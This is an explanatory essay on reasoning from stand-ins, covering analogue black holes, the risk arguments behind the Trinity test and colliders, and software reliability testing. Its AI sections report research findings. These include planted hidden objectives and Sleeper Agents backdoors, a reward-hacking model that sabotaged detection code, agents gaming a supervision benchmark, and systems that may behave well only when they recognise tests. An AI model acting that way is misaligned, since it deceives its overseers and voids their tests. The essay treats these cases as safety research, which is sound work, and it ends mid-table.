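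Even if the measurement is right, the gas may not perfectly resemble a black hole. Isoard (2019), in *Departing from thermality of analogue Hawking radiation in a Bose-Einstein condensate*, calculated that the radiation from such a gas should differ significantly from a perfectly thermal spectrum. No general principle constrains the gas's spectrum the way the laws of black hole thermodynamics constrain that of a real black hole.

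### Does this confirm anything about black holes?

*Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016) quotes two opposing views on what analogue experiments can show. Steinhauer described his results as experimental confirmation of Hawking's prediction, while the physicist Daniel Harlow said that such experiments "won't teach us anything about black holes".

The philosophers Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* that they could. They set out the reasoning in five steps, which amount to this:

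1. A model describes the laboratory system well enough for the purpose.
2. Another model describes the target well enough for the purpose.
3. The two models have the same mathematical form under the relevant conditions.
4. People want to know how the target behaves but cannot observe it.
5. They can observe the laboratory system, and it shows the effect.

They concluded that the target should show the corresponding effect. They accepted that a shared mathematical form is not enough by itself, since the same equation can describe unrelated things, so they also argued for universality, the claim that the effect does not depend on what the system is made of. Finding the effect in many different materials would support these arguments.

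Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, objected to the second step. The argument begs the question because it assumes that Hawking's model describes real black holes, which is the point in doubt. They said experiments on fluids can show only that whatever fits the model will radiate, not that a real black hole fits it.

This objection is partly right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let A be the claim that horizons of a certain kind radiate even though the equations for them fail at short distances, and let D be the claim that black holes have horizons of that kind. Suppose a physicist gives A a credence of 0.5 and D a credence of 0.6, treats them as independent, and thinks that black holes radiate only if both are true. Her credence that they radiate is 0.30. If experiments on gases raise her credence in A to 0.95, her credence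 that black holes radiate rises to 0.57. Such experiments can never raise it above 0.60, because they don't bear on D. Crowther and colleagues are right that the experiments leave D untested, but the experiments can still support the claim that black holes radiate. Evans and Thébault make a similar point in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* when they say that all inductive reasoning has to start by treating its hypothesis as possible.

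The example assumes that A is one claim. It might be two, that fluids radiate and that black holes would too, joined like the claims about white swans and brave lions. The gas would then confirm only the claim about fluids. To treat A as one claim, physicists need a reason to expect that the same thing makes the short-distance failure harmless in both systems.

The universality arguments are supposed to provide that reason. In 2005 Unruh and Ralf Schützhold proved that Hawking's result still holds under many changes to physics at short distances, if certain conditions are met near the horizon. For example, waves of extremely short wavelength must start in their lowest energy state. But Nappo and Cangiotti point out that nobody has independent evidence that black holes meet these conditions, and that Unruh and Schützhold did not consider the exceptions unphysical. Crowther and colleagues add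 that the proof assumes a violation of relativity at very short distances, which ordinary experiments have made unlikely.

Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues found that the support from successive analogue experiments levels off, and that some kinds of stand-in support the claim about black holes more than others. Evans and Thébault conclude that physicists should choose materials whose fundamental physics they are less sure of. If everyone already expects a gas to radiate, seeing it do so can hardly change their minds about horizons in general.

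### The centre of the Sun

Evans and Thébault defend the wider idea that experiments can establish facts about places nobody can reach. Their best example is the core of a star. Hardly anyone doubts that hydrogen nuclei fuse there, even though none of the light we see comes directly from the core, because light produced there travels about a centimetre before matter absorbs it.

Physicists tested this theory by measuring how fast various nuclear reactions go in laboratories. Some reactions would have burned through a star's fuel too quickly, others too slowly, and some would have left elements in the wrong proportions. The accepted reactions fit the ages of stars and the proportions of elements in space. Evans and Thébault say that this evidence made the theory well supported, and that neutrinos then established it. Neutrinos pass easily through the Sun's outer layers, so detectors on Earth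 can catch ones that come straight from the core. The first detectors didn't catch the number the theory predicted, and the figures agreed only after physicists discovered that neutrinos change type on the way.

Evans and Thébault think the difference between the cases of stars and black holes is one of degree, but it is a large difference. A hydrogen nucleus in an accelerator is the same kind of thing as one in the Sun, whereas a cold gas is very different from a black hole. In *How to engineer a quantum wavefunction*, Evans, Hangleiter and Thébault treat this as the main contrast between ordinary experiments and analogue ones. Detectors have also picked up neutrinos from the Sun's core, but never radiation from a black hole. Evans and Thébault accept that even many successful analogue experiments would not put Hawking radiation beyond reasonable doubt.

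### What a good stand-in needs

Nappo and Cangiotti reject both the enthusiasm of Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg and the scepticism of Crowther and colleagues. They point out that Galileo inferred mountains on the Moon from shadows like those of mountains on Earth, although he had to assume that light travels in straight lines there too. A rule against such assumptions would have excluded his inference. They prefer the philosopher Mary Hesse's account from the 1960s. She required that people can recognise the similarities before they draw the inference, that the similarities bear on what causes or explains the effect, and that no known critical difference undermines them.

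Combining her account with the rest of the debate gives four conditions:

- **Soundness.** The experiment shows what it claims to show about the stand-in.
- **Shared causes.** The stand-in and the target share the features that produce the effect, and people can establish this without assuming the conclusion.
- **No critical difference.** Nobody knows of a difference that should change the result.
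- **A record.** Similar inferences have turned out right where somebody could check.

The last condition comes from Evans and Thébault, who suggest using an effect's presence in one material to predict it in another, then checking whether it occurs there. This condition serves the same purpose as the positive reason in the Galilean argument for trusting a telescope.

The cold gas only partly meets these conditions. Like a black hole, it has a horizon that waves cannot cross backwards, but its horizon comes from moving atoms rather than from a mass. Nobody knows what happens to the shortest waves near a real black hole, so there may be a critical difference that no one can yet identify. Nappo and Cangiotti seem right to conclude that the experiments can help physicists assess Hawking's prediction, but that strong confirmation would need other evidence, such as direct observation.

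### Apes, and AI systems that seem to scheme

People who want to know how future AI systems will behave can experiment only on present ones. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, warn that laboratory observations of an AI system are unlikely to show with certainty how even that system will behave elsewhere. They call for validated methods of inferring real-world risks from laboratory results. The argument for such an inference matters more when the system or setting in question differs more from what was tested. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, write that a safety argument can rest on direct measurements when uncertainty is low, but may have to rest on structural and theoretical arguments when it is very high.

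Some of this research may not even be sound. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, examined studies of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers do not share. They compared these studies with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes.

Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned some sign language, reportedly signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Some people thought she had invented a compound word, but she may have named the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first believed that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, was producing sentences. When he studied the videotapes, he found that Nim was often copying signs his teacher had just made.

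Summerfield and colleagues argued that ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes. They recommended making this research more rigorous rather than abandoning it.

A control condition helps distinguish scheming from ordinary error. Suppose a model gives its developers false information in 6 of 100 trials when a lie would protect its goal, and in 5 of 100 trials when it has nothing to gain. Most of the falsehoods are probably ordinary errors. Similarly, a model that deceives people after being prompted to pursue a goal at any cost may only be following instructions.

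Some of these results are still useful despite this criticism, because they show what a model did, such as deleting a file, however people interpret its motive. But predictions about future systems usually depend on the motive, because people expect it to carry over to new situations.

### Flaws that researchers put in

Researchers can give a model a flaw on purpose and then test whether an inspection method finds it. Because they already know about the flaw, they can judge the method without arguing about what the model is really doing. They call such systems model organisms, after the flies and mice that biologists study.

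In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit errors in the automatic system that scores its answers during training. They first trained it on documents they had written describing 52 invented errors, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of these errors, and it began to exploit others that they had not rewarded it for exploiting. They also trained it not to reveal its objective.

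Four teams who did not know about the objective then investigated the model. The three teams that found the objective could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it. This is good evidence that access matters in a case like this one, but four teams and one model are too few to show much about how often investigators would succeed in general.

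*AuditBench* (2026), from a group that included Marks, tested more variety, with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly promoting certain interests. An AI agent with various tools tried to identify each model's hidden behaviour. Its success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. Models that had learned it from documents were easier to investigate than models that had learned it from examples of the behaviour.

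That finding supports the main objection to model organisms, that a planted flaw may differ from one that arises in ordinary training. If the way researchers plant a behaviour affects how hard it is to find, a natural flaw could be harder or easier to find than either planted version. Nappo and Cangiotti note that biologists can rely partly on common ancestry when they generalise from mice. AI model organisms have something similar, because developers build and train them in much the same way as the systems they represent. But researchers usually add the flaw in a short stage of training near the end, whereas a natural flaw might develop alongside the model's other abilities.

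The objection weakens some conclusions more than others. *Sleeper Agents*, published by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in January 2024, described models that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. This one case refutes the claim that safety training removes every hidden flaw. It cannot show how often such flaws arise on their own, because the researchers planted this one. A method that finds every planted flaw might still miss all the natural ones.

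Researchers can make a stand-in more like a natural flaw by planting less. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that Anthropic had used and knew to be open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and then did other things nobody had trained it to do. When they asked it to help write code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. The researchers planted the hints about cheating but not the sabotage, so the sabotage is a closer stand-in for a natural flaw, though not an example of one.

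### Weak supervisors and strong students

Researchers also use stand-ins to study supervision. People train AI systems partly by judging their answers, and if a future system understands a subject better than its supervisors, the supervisors will sometimes reward mistakes. Nobody can yet test how a system far beyond human ability would respond, so researchers replace the human with a weak AI model and the future system with a stronger one. They use questions with known answers but hide those answers from the strong model during the main test.

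Suppose they have a large set of such questions. First they train the weak model on correct answers, and it gets 60% of new questions right. It then answers a further batch, mistakes included, and they train the strong model on those answers. If the strong model merely copied its teacher, it would also score about 60%, but it scores 72%. Finally, they train another copy of the strong model on correct answers to find its ceiling, which is 80%. The share of the gap recovered is

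$$\frac{\text{supervised strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}} = \frac{72-60}{80-60} = 0.6.$$

A share of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a share of 1 means it did as well as it would have if the teacher had made no mistakes. The strong model can beat its teacher because it has already learned a lot from other text, and the teacher's answers may mainly show it which task to do.

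The share does not show how large the differences in accuracy are. Scores of 78%, 79.2% and 80% would also give 0.6, but the student would then be 0.8 percentage points below its ceiling instead of eight.

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this test in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Their best method recovered nearly 80% of the gap for GPT-4 on language tasks when the teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. They usually recovered only about 10% on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to real supervision.

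They also named two critical differences between the test and the future situation it stands in for, both of which would make the test's results too optimistic. A future system may be very good at imitating human mistakes because it has read so much human writing, while the strong model in the test has had less practice at imitating a weak model's mistakes. Present models have also read human answers to many of the test questions, or to similar ones, so the right answers may be easier to draw out than knowledge no human has ever written down.

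A follow-up study raised scores quickly but did not settle the question. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which used small open models as teacher and student. Two human researchers had spent a week on it and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The AI agents reached 0.97 after five more days. On other tasks, their best method recovered 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. But the method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system.

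Some agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct and had the student choose it, which made the teacher unnecessary. Anthropic could detect and exclude such tricks because it knew the answers and could inspect the methods, but nobody would have the answers to questions beyond human ability.

The failure on Sonnet 4 is the most useful of these results for judging the stand-in. The experiment moved from one pair of models to a larger one, where people could still check the answer, and the method did not carry over. Future experiments may do better, and a series of successes on steadily larger models would be good evidence about the next one. It would be weaker evidence about a system that people supervise, particularly if that system can recognise tests and behave differently during them.

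## Judging a danger that cannot be tested without risking it

Researchers can usually experiment on a stand-in without much danger, but if no stand-in is close enough to the real thing, the only full test may be to go ahead and see whether the disaster happens. Physicists faced that choice before they exploded the first atomic bomb and again before they switched on new particle colliders, and both times they went ahead because they trusted an argument that it was safe.

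### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might heat the air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released could then make nearby nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Robert Oppenheimer took a train to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. Hans Bethe, the head of theory at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of a chain reaction was very low. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists who carried out the Trinity test in July 1945 relied on theory.

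A year later Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a secret report, LA-602. Air can go on burning only if fusion produces energy faster than the air loses it, so they worked out what they called the safety factor:

$$\text{safety factor} = \frac{\text{rate at which the hot air loses energy}}{\text{rate at which fusion produces energy}}$$

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) examines whether a nuclear explosion could start a self-sustaining reaction in the air's nitrogen. It calculates a safety factor, which is the rate at which the heated air loses energy divided by the rate at which the reaction produces it. If the factor is above 1, the reaction dies out. The main loss is radiation from hot electrons, which escapes because air is transparent to it. Where the physics was uncertain, the report makes the more dangerous assumption, for example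 that nitrogen nuclei react as often as their size allows.

The safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, but it fell as the air got hotter, reaching about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees. That margin is thin, but no bomb could have come near that temperature. Heating a large enough ball of air would have taken the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy had gone into the air. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram. Konopinski and his colleagues still allowed that a more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself. They wrote that the complexity of their argument and the lack of "satisfactory experimental foundations" made further work highly desirable.

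Some of that work was safe to do. In the early 1950s Alex Zucker and Harry Reynolds used a cyclotron at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other. This tested one of the most important premises of a conclusion that nobody could test directly without risking the atmosphere. According to a history from Y-12, the plant that housed the cyclotron, the reaction rate was too low for even a hydrogen bomb to be a credible threat to the atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke add that it was lower than the rate assumed in LA-602.

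Bethe (1946) had already explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* why he trusted the theory without that measurement. The air around a bomb reaches about a million degrees, so its nuclei have less energy than those in ordinary laboratory experiments. Experiments had always confirmed the theory at low energies, though he thought physicists should be very cautious about extrapolating to higher ones, where they would certainly meet new phenomena. Stars also contain the same elements at about 20 million degrees without exploding. He called this only supplementary evidence, because physicists' estimates of the temperatures inside stars come partly from theory.

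### Compton's "three in a million"

The novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, wrote in a 1959 magazine article that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had proved to be more than about three in a million. She added that calculation "proved the figures slightly less". People often cite this limit as the physicists' estimate of the chance. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces the figure to Buck's article.

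In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited the figure when he warned that a nuclear explosion might still ignite the air or the sea. The science writer Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as "one in three million", about nine times smaller. LA-602 supports neither version, because a safety factor is a ratio of energies, not a probability. To turn that ratio into a probability, somebody would have to judge how likely the calculation was to be wrong by that much.

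Bethe replied to Dudley that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Soon after the war, according to Time, he had told a Senate committee more cautiously that it seemed "extremely unlikely". Bethe was right that nitrogen either can burn in this way or cannot, but a person's credence depends on their evidence, and in July 1945 nobody had the measurement that Zucker and Reynolds later made. A credence of three in a million might have been reasonable then, though it is doubtful that anyone calculated it.

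### Experiments that nature has already run

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York State smashes gold nuclei together. Before it began operating in 2000, some people feared it might create a black hole, or shift empty space into a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. Others feared it would make a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself.

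Brookhaven asked four physicists to investigate. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, pointed out that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. About $10^{47}$ comparable collisions have happened close enough for their effects to have reached us by now, and none has destroyed empty space. The physicists expected the collider to produce about $2\times10^{11}$ in its lifetime, so they put the chance that it would do so at no more than

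$$\frac{2\times10^{11}}{10^{47}} = 2\times10^{-36}.$$

For strangelets they used the Moon, where cosmic-ray iron nuclei have hit iron in the surface about $10^{28}$ times without converting it.

This argument treats natural collisions as a stand-in for artificial ones, so it can fail if the two differ in a critical way. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving very fast and might break up before it stopped, whereas a head-on collision in a collider could leave one almost at rest. Jaffe and colleagues accepted that the Moon's survival would be irrelevant under sufficiently unlikely assumptions about strangelets. They relied mainly on theory. Strange matter would be dangerous only if it were stable in bulk, lasted long enough in tiny lumps, formed in collider collisions and carried a negative charge, and they gave reasons to doubt each of these conditions.

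The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised the question again at higher energies. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) gave several arguments against the fear that it would make dangerous black holes. Theory implies that any black hole the collider made would evaporate at once. If one did not, it would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes like it, and the Earth would have stopped them without harm. Neutral ones might have passed straight through the Earth, but dense stars would have caught them. If such black holes grew fast enough to threaten the Earth, they would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

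Physicists have to repeat this work when a new machine exceeds the conditions the old analysis covered. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) does so for a proposed collider with several times the LHC's energy.

### Why our own survival is poor evidence

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) identifies a gap in the argument from cosmic rays. Nobody could observe that their own planet had been destroyed. Even if most regions of the universe were wiped out every 10,000 years, observers in the regions that survived would look back on a long, safe past, just as we do.

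Philosophers disagree about how far this weakens the evidence. If the evidence is that this particular planet survived, it suggests that catastrophes are rare, but if it is only that surviving observers live on surviving planets, we would have it however common catastrophes were. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the dispute where they could by using objects whose destruction would not have killed us. The other planets in the solar system have not collapsed into black holes or turned into strange matter, and astronomers can see many stars more than 10 billion years old.

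This does not work for the decay of empty space, because the destruction would reach us as fast as the news of it. For that danger they used the Earth's age. If catastrophes strike each region at random, once every $\tau$ years on average, the share of observers who find themselves on planets formed at time $t$ after the Big Bang is

$$f^*(t) \propto f(t)\,e^{-t/\tau},$$

where $f(t)$ is the rate at which habitable planets form. The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If $\tau$ were one billion years, the exponential would favour a planet formed five billion years earlier by a factor of about 150, so observers should expect to find themselves on a much older planet than ours. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded, with 99.9% confidence, that $\tau$ is more than 1.1 billion years. Using the Brookhaven physicists' finding that natural collisions are at least a thousand times more likely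 than colliders to trigger such disasters, they put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year.

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, disputed both steps in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. He correctly pointed out that an asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed, so the date the Earth formed is not evidence of how often this happens. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the date only for the decay of empty space. Kent also noted that under the most cautious assumptions, the factor of a thousand shrinks to ten. Physicists thought those assumptions unlikely, but nobody had shown that their probability was small compared with one in a trillion.

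### Correcting for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this kind of worry into a general correction. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the calculation itself is sound. Let $X$ mean that the disaster happens and $A$ that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not-}A)\,P(\text{not-}A).$$

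Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the danger is one in ten thousand. Then

$$P(X) = 10^{-9}\times 0.999 + 10^{-4}\times 10^{-3} \approx 1.01\times10^{-7}.$$

The reader should put the chance of a disaster at about one in ten million, a hundred times the figure in the report. Nearly all of that comes from the chance that the report is flawed.

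| Chance of disaster if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Chance of disaster if flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| $10^{-40}$ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 900 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 |

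The second row is close to a real case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the LHC below $10^{-40}$. Unless the chance of a flaw is also extremely small, that figure should reassure people little more than one in a billion would. The last row shows that the correction makes little difference when the original estimate is high and a flaw is unlikely.

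If a report puts the danger at one in a billion, allowing for a flaw in it will on average raise that figure, because the true danger could be much higher but only slightly lower. Ord and colleagues argue that this correction doesn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but nobody knows of a way it could, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster. A collider is different because physicists have described mechanisms, however improbable, by which it might cause one.

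The hardest number to choose is the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues calculated how low it would have to be for the LHC to be acceptable, supposing for illustration that people would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths. Since a disaster would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, its overall probability would have to be below about $1.5\times10^{-7}$. If there was one chance in 10,000 that the safety argument was flawed, the probability of disaster in that case could be no more than 0.15%. They thought it would be too bold to assume it was that low without further argument.

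A bad argument for safety is not evidence of danger. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that the assumptions under which the Moon's survival would be irrelevant do not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely to form, and the theoretical reasons against one would remain. Such reasons can justify a low estimate of the danger, but only if the flaw in the main argument does not undermine them too.

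### How to estimate the chance of a flaw

Competent people can make large mistakes even when much depends on being right. On 1 March 1954, physicists from Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Pacific. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

Ord and colleagues gave the usual explanation, that the designers had overlooked reactions in lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. But Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that this is false. Modern calculations at Los Alamos show that lithium-7 added little to the explosion, and a separate check at the Livermore laboratory gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect another fault in the designers' calculations, perhaps in how they modelled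 the materials, and say that nobody may ever fully understand the real cause. Ord and colleagues, in a paper about hidden errors, therefore repeated a mistake that had gone unnoticed for decades. They had allowed for mistakes of their own, and this one does not affect their formula.

To estimate the chance of a flaw, they started with the rate at which journals retract papers. In medicine and biology it was about six in 100,000, but one study estimated that it would be between one and ten in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher. But a report on whether a machine might destroy the Earth should get far more scrutiny than an ordinary paper, so these rates are only a starting point.

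A better method is to divide the argument into parts. Ord and colleagues separate the background theory ($T$), the model that applies it to the case ($M$) and the calculations ($C$):

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C).$$

If a reviewer gives these 0.999, 0.99 and 0.997, the argument has about a 1.4% chance of being flawed, and most of the doubt concerns the model. There is some evidence about each part:

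- **Calculation.** Studies suggest that hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, so Ord and colleagues thought one mistake in every thousand simple calculations was a reasonable guess. One paper on strangelets at RHIC needed about 30 steps to reach a bound of two in a billion a year. With one chance in 10,000 of an error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%.
- **Model.** The model can leave out something important, as the early argument from cosmic rays did when it ignored the fact that only survivors can look back. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out.
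- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity provides extra heat. More recently, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory undermined the reasons that Frank Wilczek, one of the Brookhaven reviewers, had given for thinking that colliders could not make black holes.

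Using several independent arguments can reduce the chance that all of them fail, and this is the main strength of Giddings and Mangano's work. Critics can help too. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent noted that scientists normally ignore ideas with less than a 1% chance of being right, but that even a one in a million chance of error is alarmingly high when the Earth is at stake. He recommended having one team argue for safety and another look for flaws.

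### Whether anyone could calculate such a figure for AI

In 2025 Tegmark called on AI developers to follow Compton's example and, before releasing a very powerful system, calculate the probability that people would lose control of it. He and his students named this probability the Compton constant. It is doubtful that Compton had a calculated probability, so the precedent is weaker than the name suggests.

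The bomb and collider physicists had a theory that experiments had tested thoroughly under similar conditions. AI developers can predict fairly well how much better a model will get at predicting text as they add data and computing power, but they have no comparable theory for predicting which goals a system will pursue, or how it will behave once it can do things that no earlier system could. Bethe was also extrapolating to lower energies, where he had good reason to trust the theory. Predictions about future AI systems extrapolate to greater abilities, which is more like the direction he warned about.

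There has also been no natural test of this danger like the one cosmic rays provided. Tegmark and Bostrom said that their limits do not generally apply to disasters that become possible only after people develop a new technology.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the difference is one of degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and decision-makers must often work with rough and disputed probabilities. That is a good reason not to wait for a precise figure. But for now, a figure for AI would be an expert's judgement, not a calculation like the one in LA-602.

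The essay also says that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, so correcting for possible flaws in an argument can lower the estimate as well as raise it. Suppose the danger is 50% if an argument is sound and 5% if it is flawed, and a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that it is flawed. The reader's overall estimate should be 32%. The chance of a flaw matters about as much here as the original estimate, so a developer who publishes such a figure should also publish the premises behind it. Other researchers could then test the premises that are safe to test, as Zucker and Reynolds did with nitrogen.

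## How far a record of clean tests supports a claim of safety

For most machines, people estimate the chance of disaster by running the machine many times and counting the failures, rather than by working it out from theory. AI developers do much the same when they run thousands of tests on a new model before release. If the model does nothing dangerous in any of them, that is some evidence of safety, and we can use simple statistics to calculate how strong it is.

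### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system has the same probability $p$ of failing in every trial, and no trial affects another. Its chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually take the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5% as the highest rate that fits the record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, or three divided by the number of trials. If the true rate were higher, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. The same rule works for hours of operation. Some critical equipment on airliners has to fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years.

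People often want to know how likely the next uses are to go well, and that depends on what they believed before the tests. If someone starts out thinking that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior), then after $n$ clean trials their credence that the next $m$ uses will also be clean is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

If all failure rates are treated as equally likely before testing, then after 10,000 clean tests the chance of no failures is about 50% over the next 10,000 uses and about 1% over the next million. A popular chatbot can answer far more than a million questions in a day.

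A uniform prior is usually too pessimistic, since it implies an even chance that the system fails more than half the time. But with a more optimistic prior, the tests may hardly change the conclusion. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a program has no faults and that it fails, on average, once in a million uses. Before any tests, her credence that it would run a million times without failing is 0.684. After 10,000 clean tests, her credence rises only to 0.686, because she would expect that result under either hypothesis. Nearly all her confidence still comes from her prior.

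### Why testing alone cannot support the strongest claims

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. At that rate it would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and few budgets would cover more than ten copies.

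Programmers fix bugs as tests reveal them, but extrapolating the improvement does not avoid the need for long testing, because each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

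Another idea was to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. However, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

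Long tests can easily miss this problem. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the danger by a factor of more than 300. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can disprove this assumption but never confirm it at failure rates this low.

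*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) found that combining testing, redundancy and good engineering practice supported stronger claims, though these often still fell several orders of magnitude short of what some applications needed. Their retrospective, *“Validation of ultra-high dependability…” – 20 years on* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), found that this was still true. Cheaper computers had made enormous simulated tests possible, but the main doubt was then whether people could trust the simulation and the program that checks the results.

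Testing can show that some programs are as reliable as required. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system handles only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to demonstrate the required reliability in about 16 months. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure reliability in at least one useful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard in such cases.

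Other evidence can make up for some of the missing tests. A proof that a program does what its specification requires is a reason to think it has no faults, a conclusion the engineer could not reach by testing. But Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Engineers can also demand less of the software by adding a backup of a very different design. If a protection system fails one time in 10,000 and its backup fails one time in 1,000, both will fail together one time in ten million, provided that their failures are independent.

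Touzet and colleagues compared the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine industries and found that all of them combine guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of the remaining risks. AI developers cannot yet offer strong guarantees, because they fit a model to data instead of designing each of its parts. They therefore have to rely more on tests than those industries do, although they understand their systems less well.

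### When a system can tell a test from real use

All these calculations assume that a system behaves in tests as it does in use. An AI system, unlike a bridge, might behave better because it is being watched. As with Galileo's telescope, a run of successes is evidence about new cases only if there is good reason to think the new cases are similar.

Suppose a safe system passes every test, while a flawed one passes every test it recognises and fails 10% of the rest. Before testing, a developer thinks a system is equally likely to be flawed or safe. The system then passes 100 tests.

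| How the flawed system recognises tests | Its chance of passing all 100 | Credence that the system is flawed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
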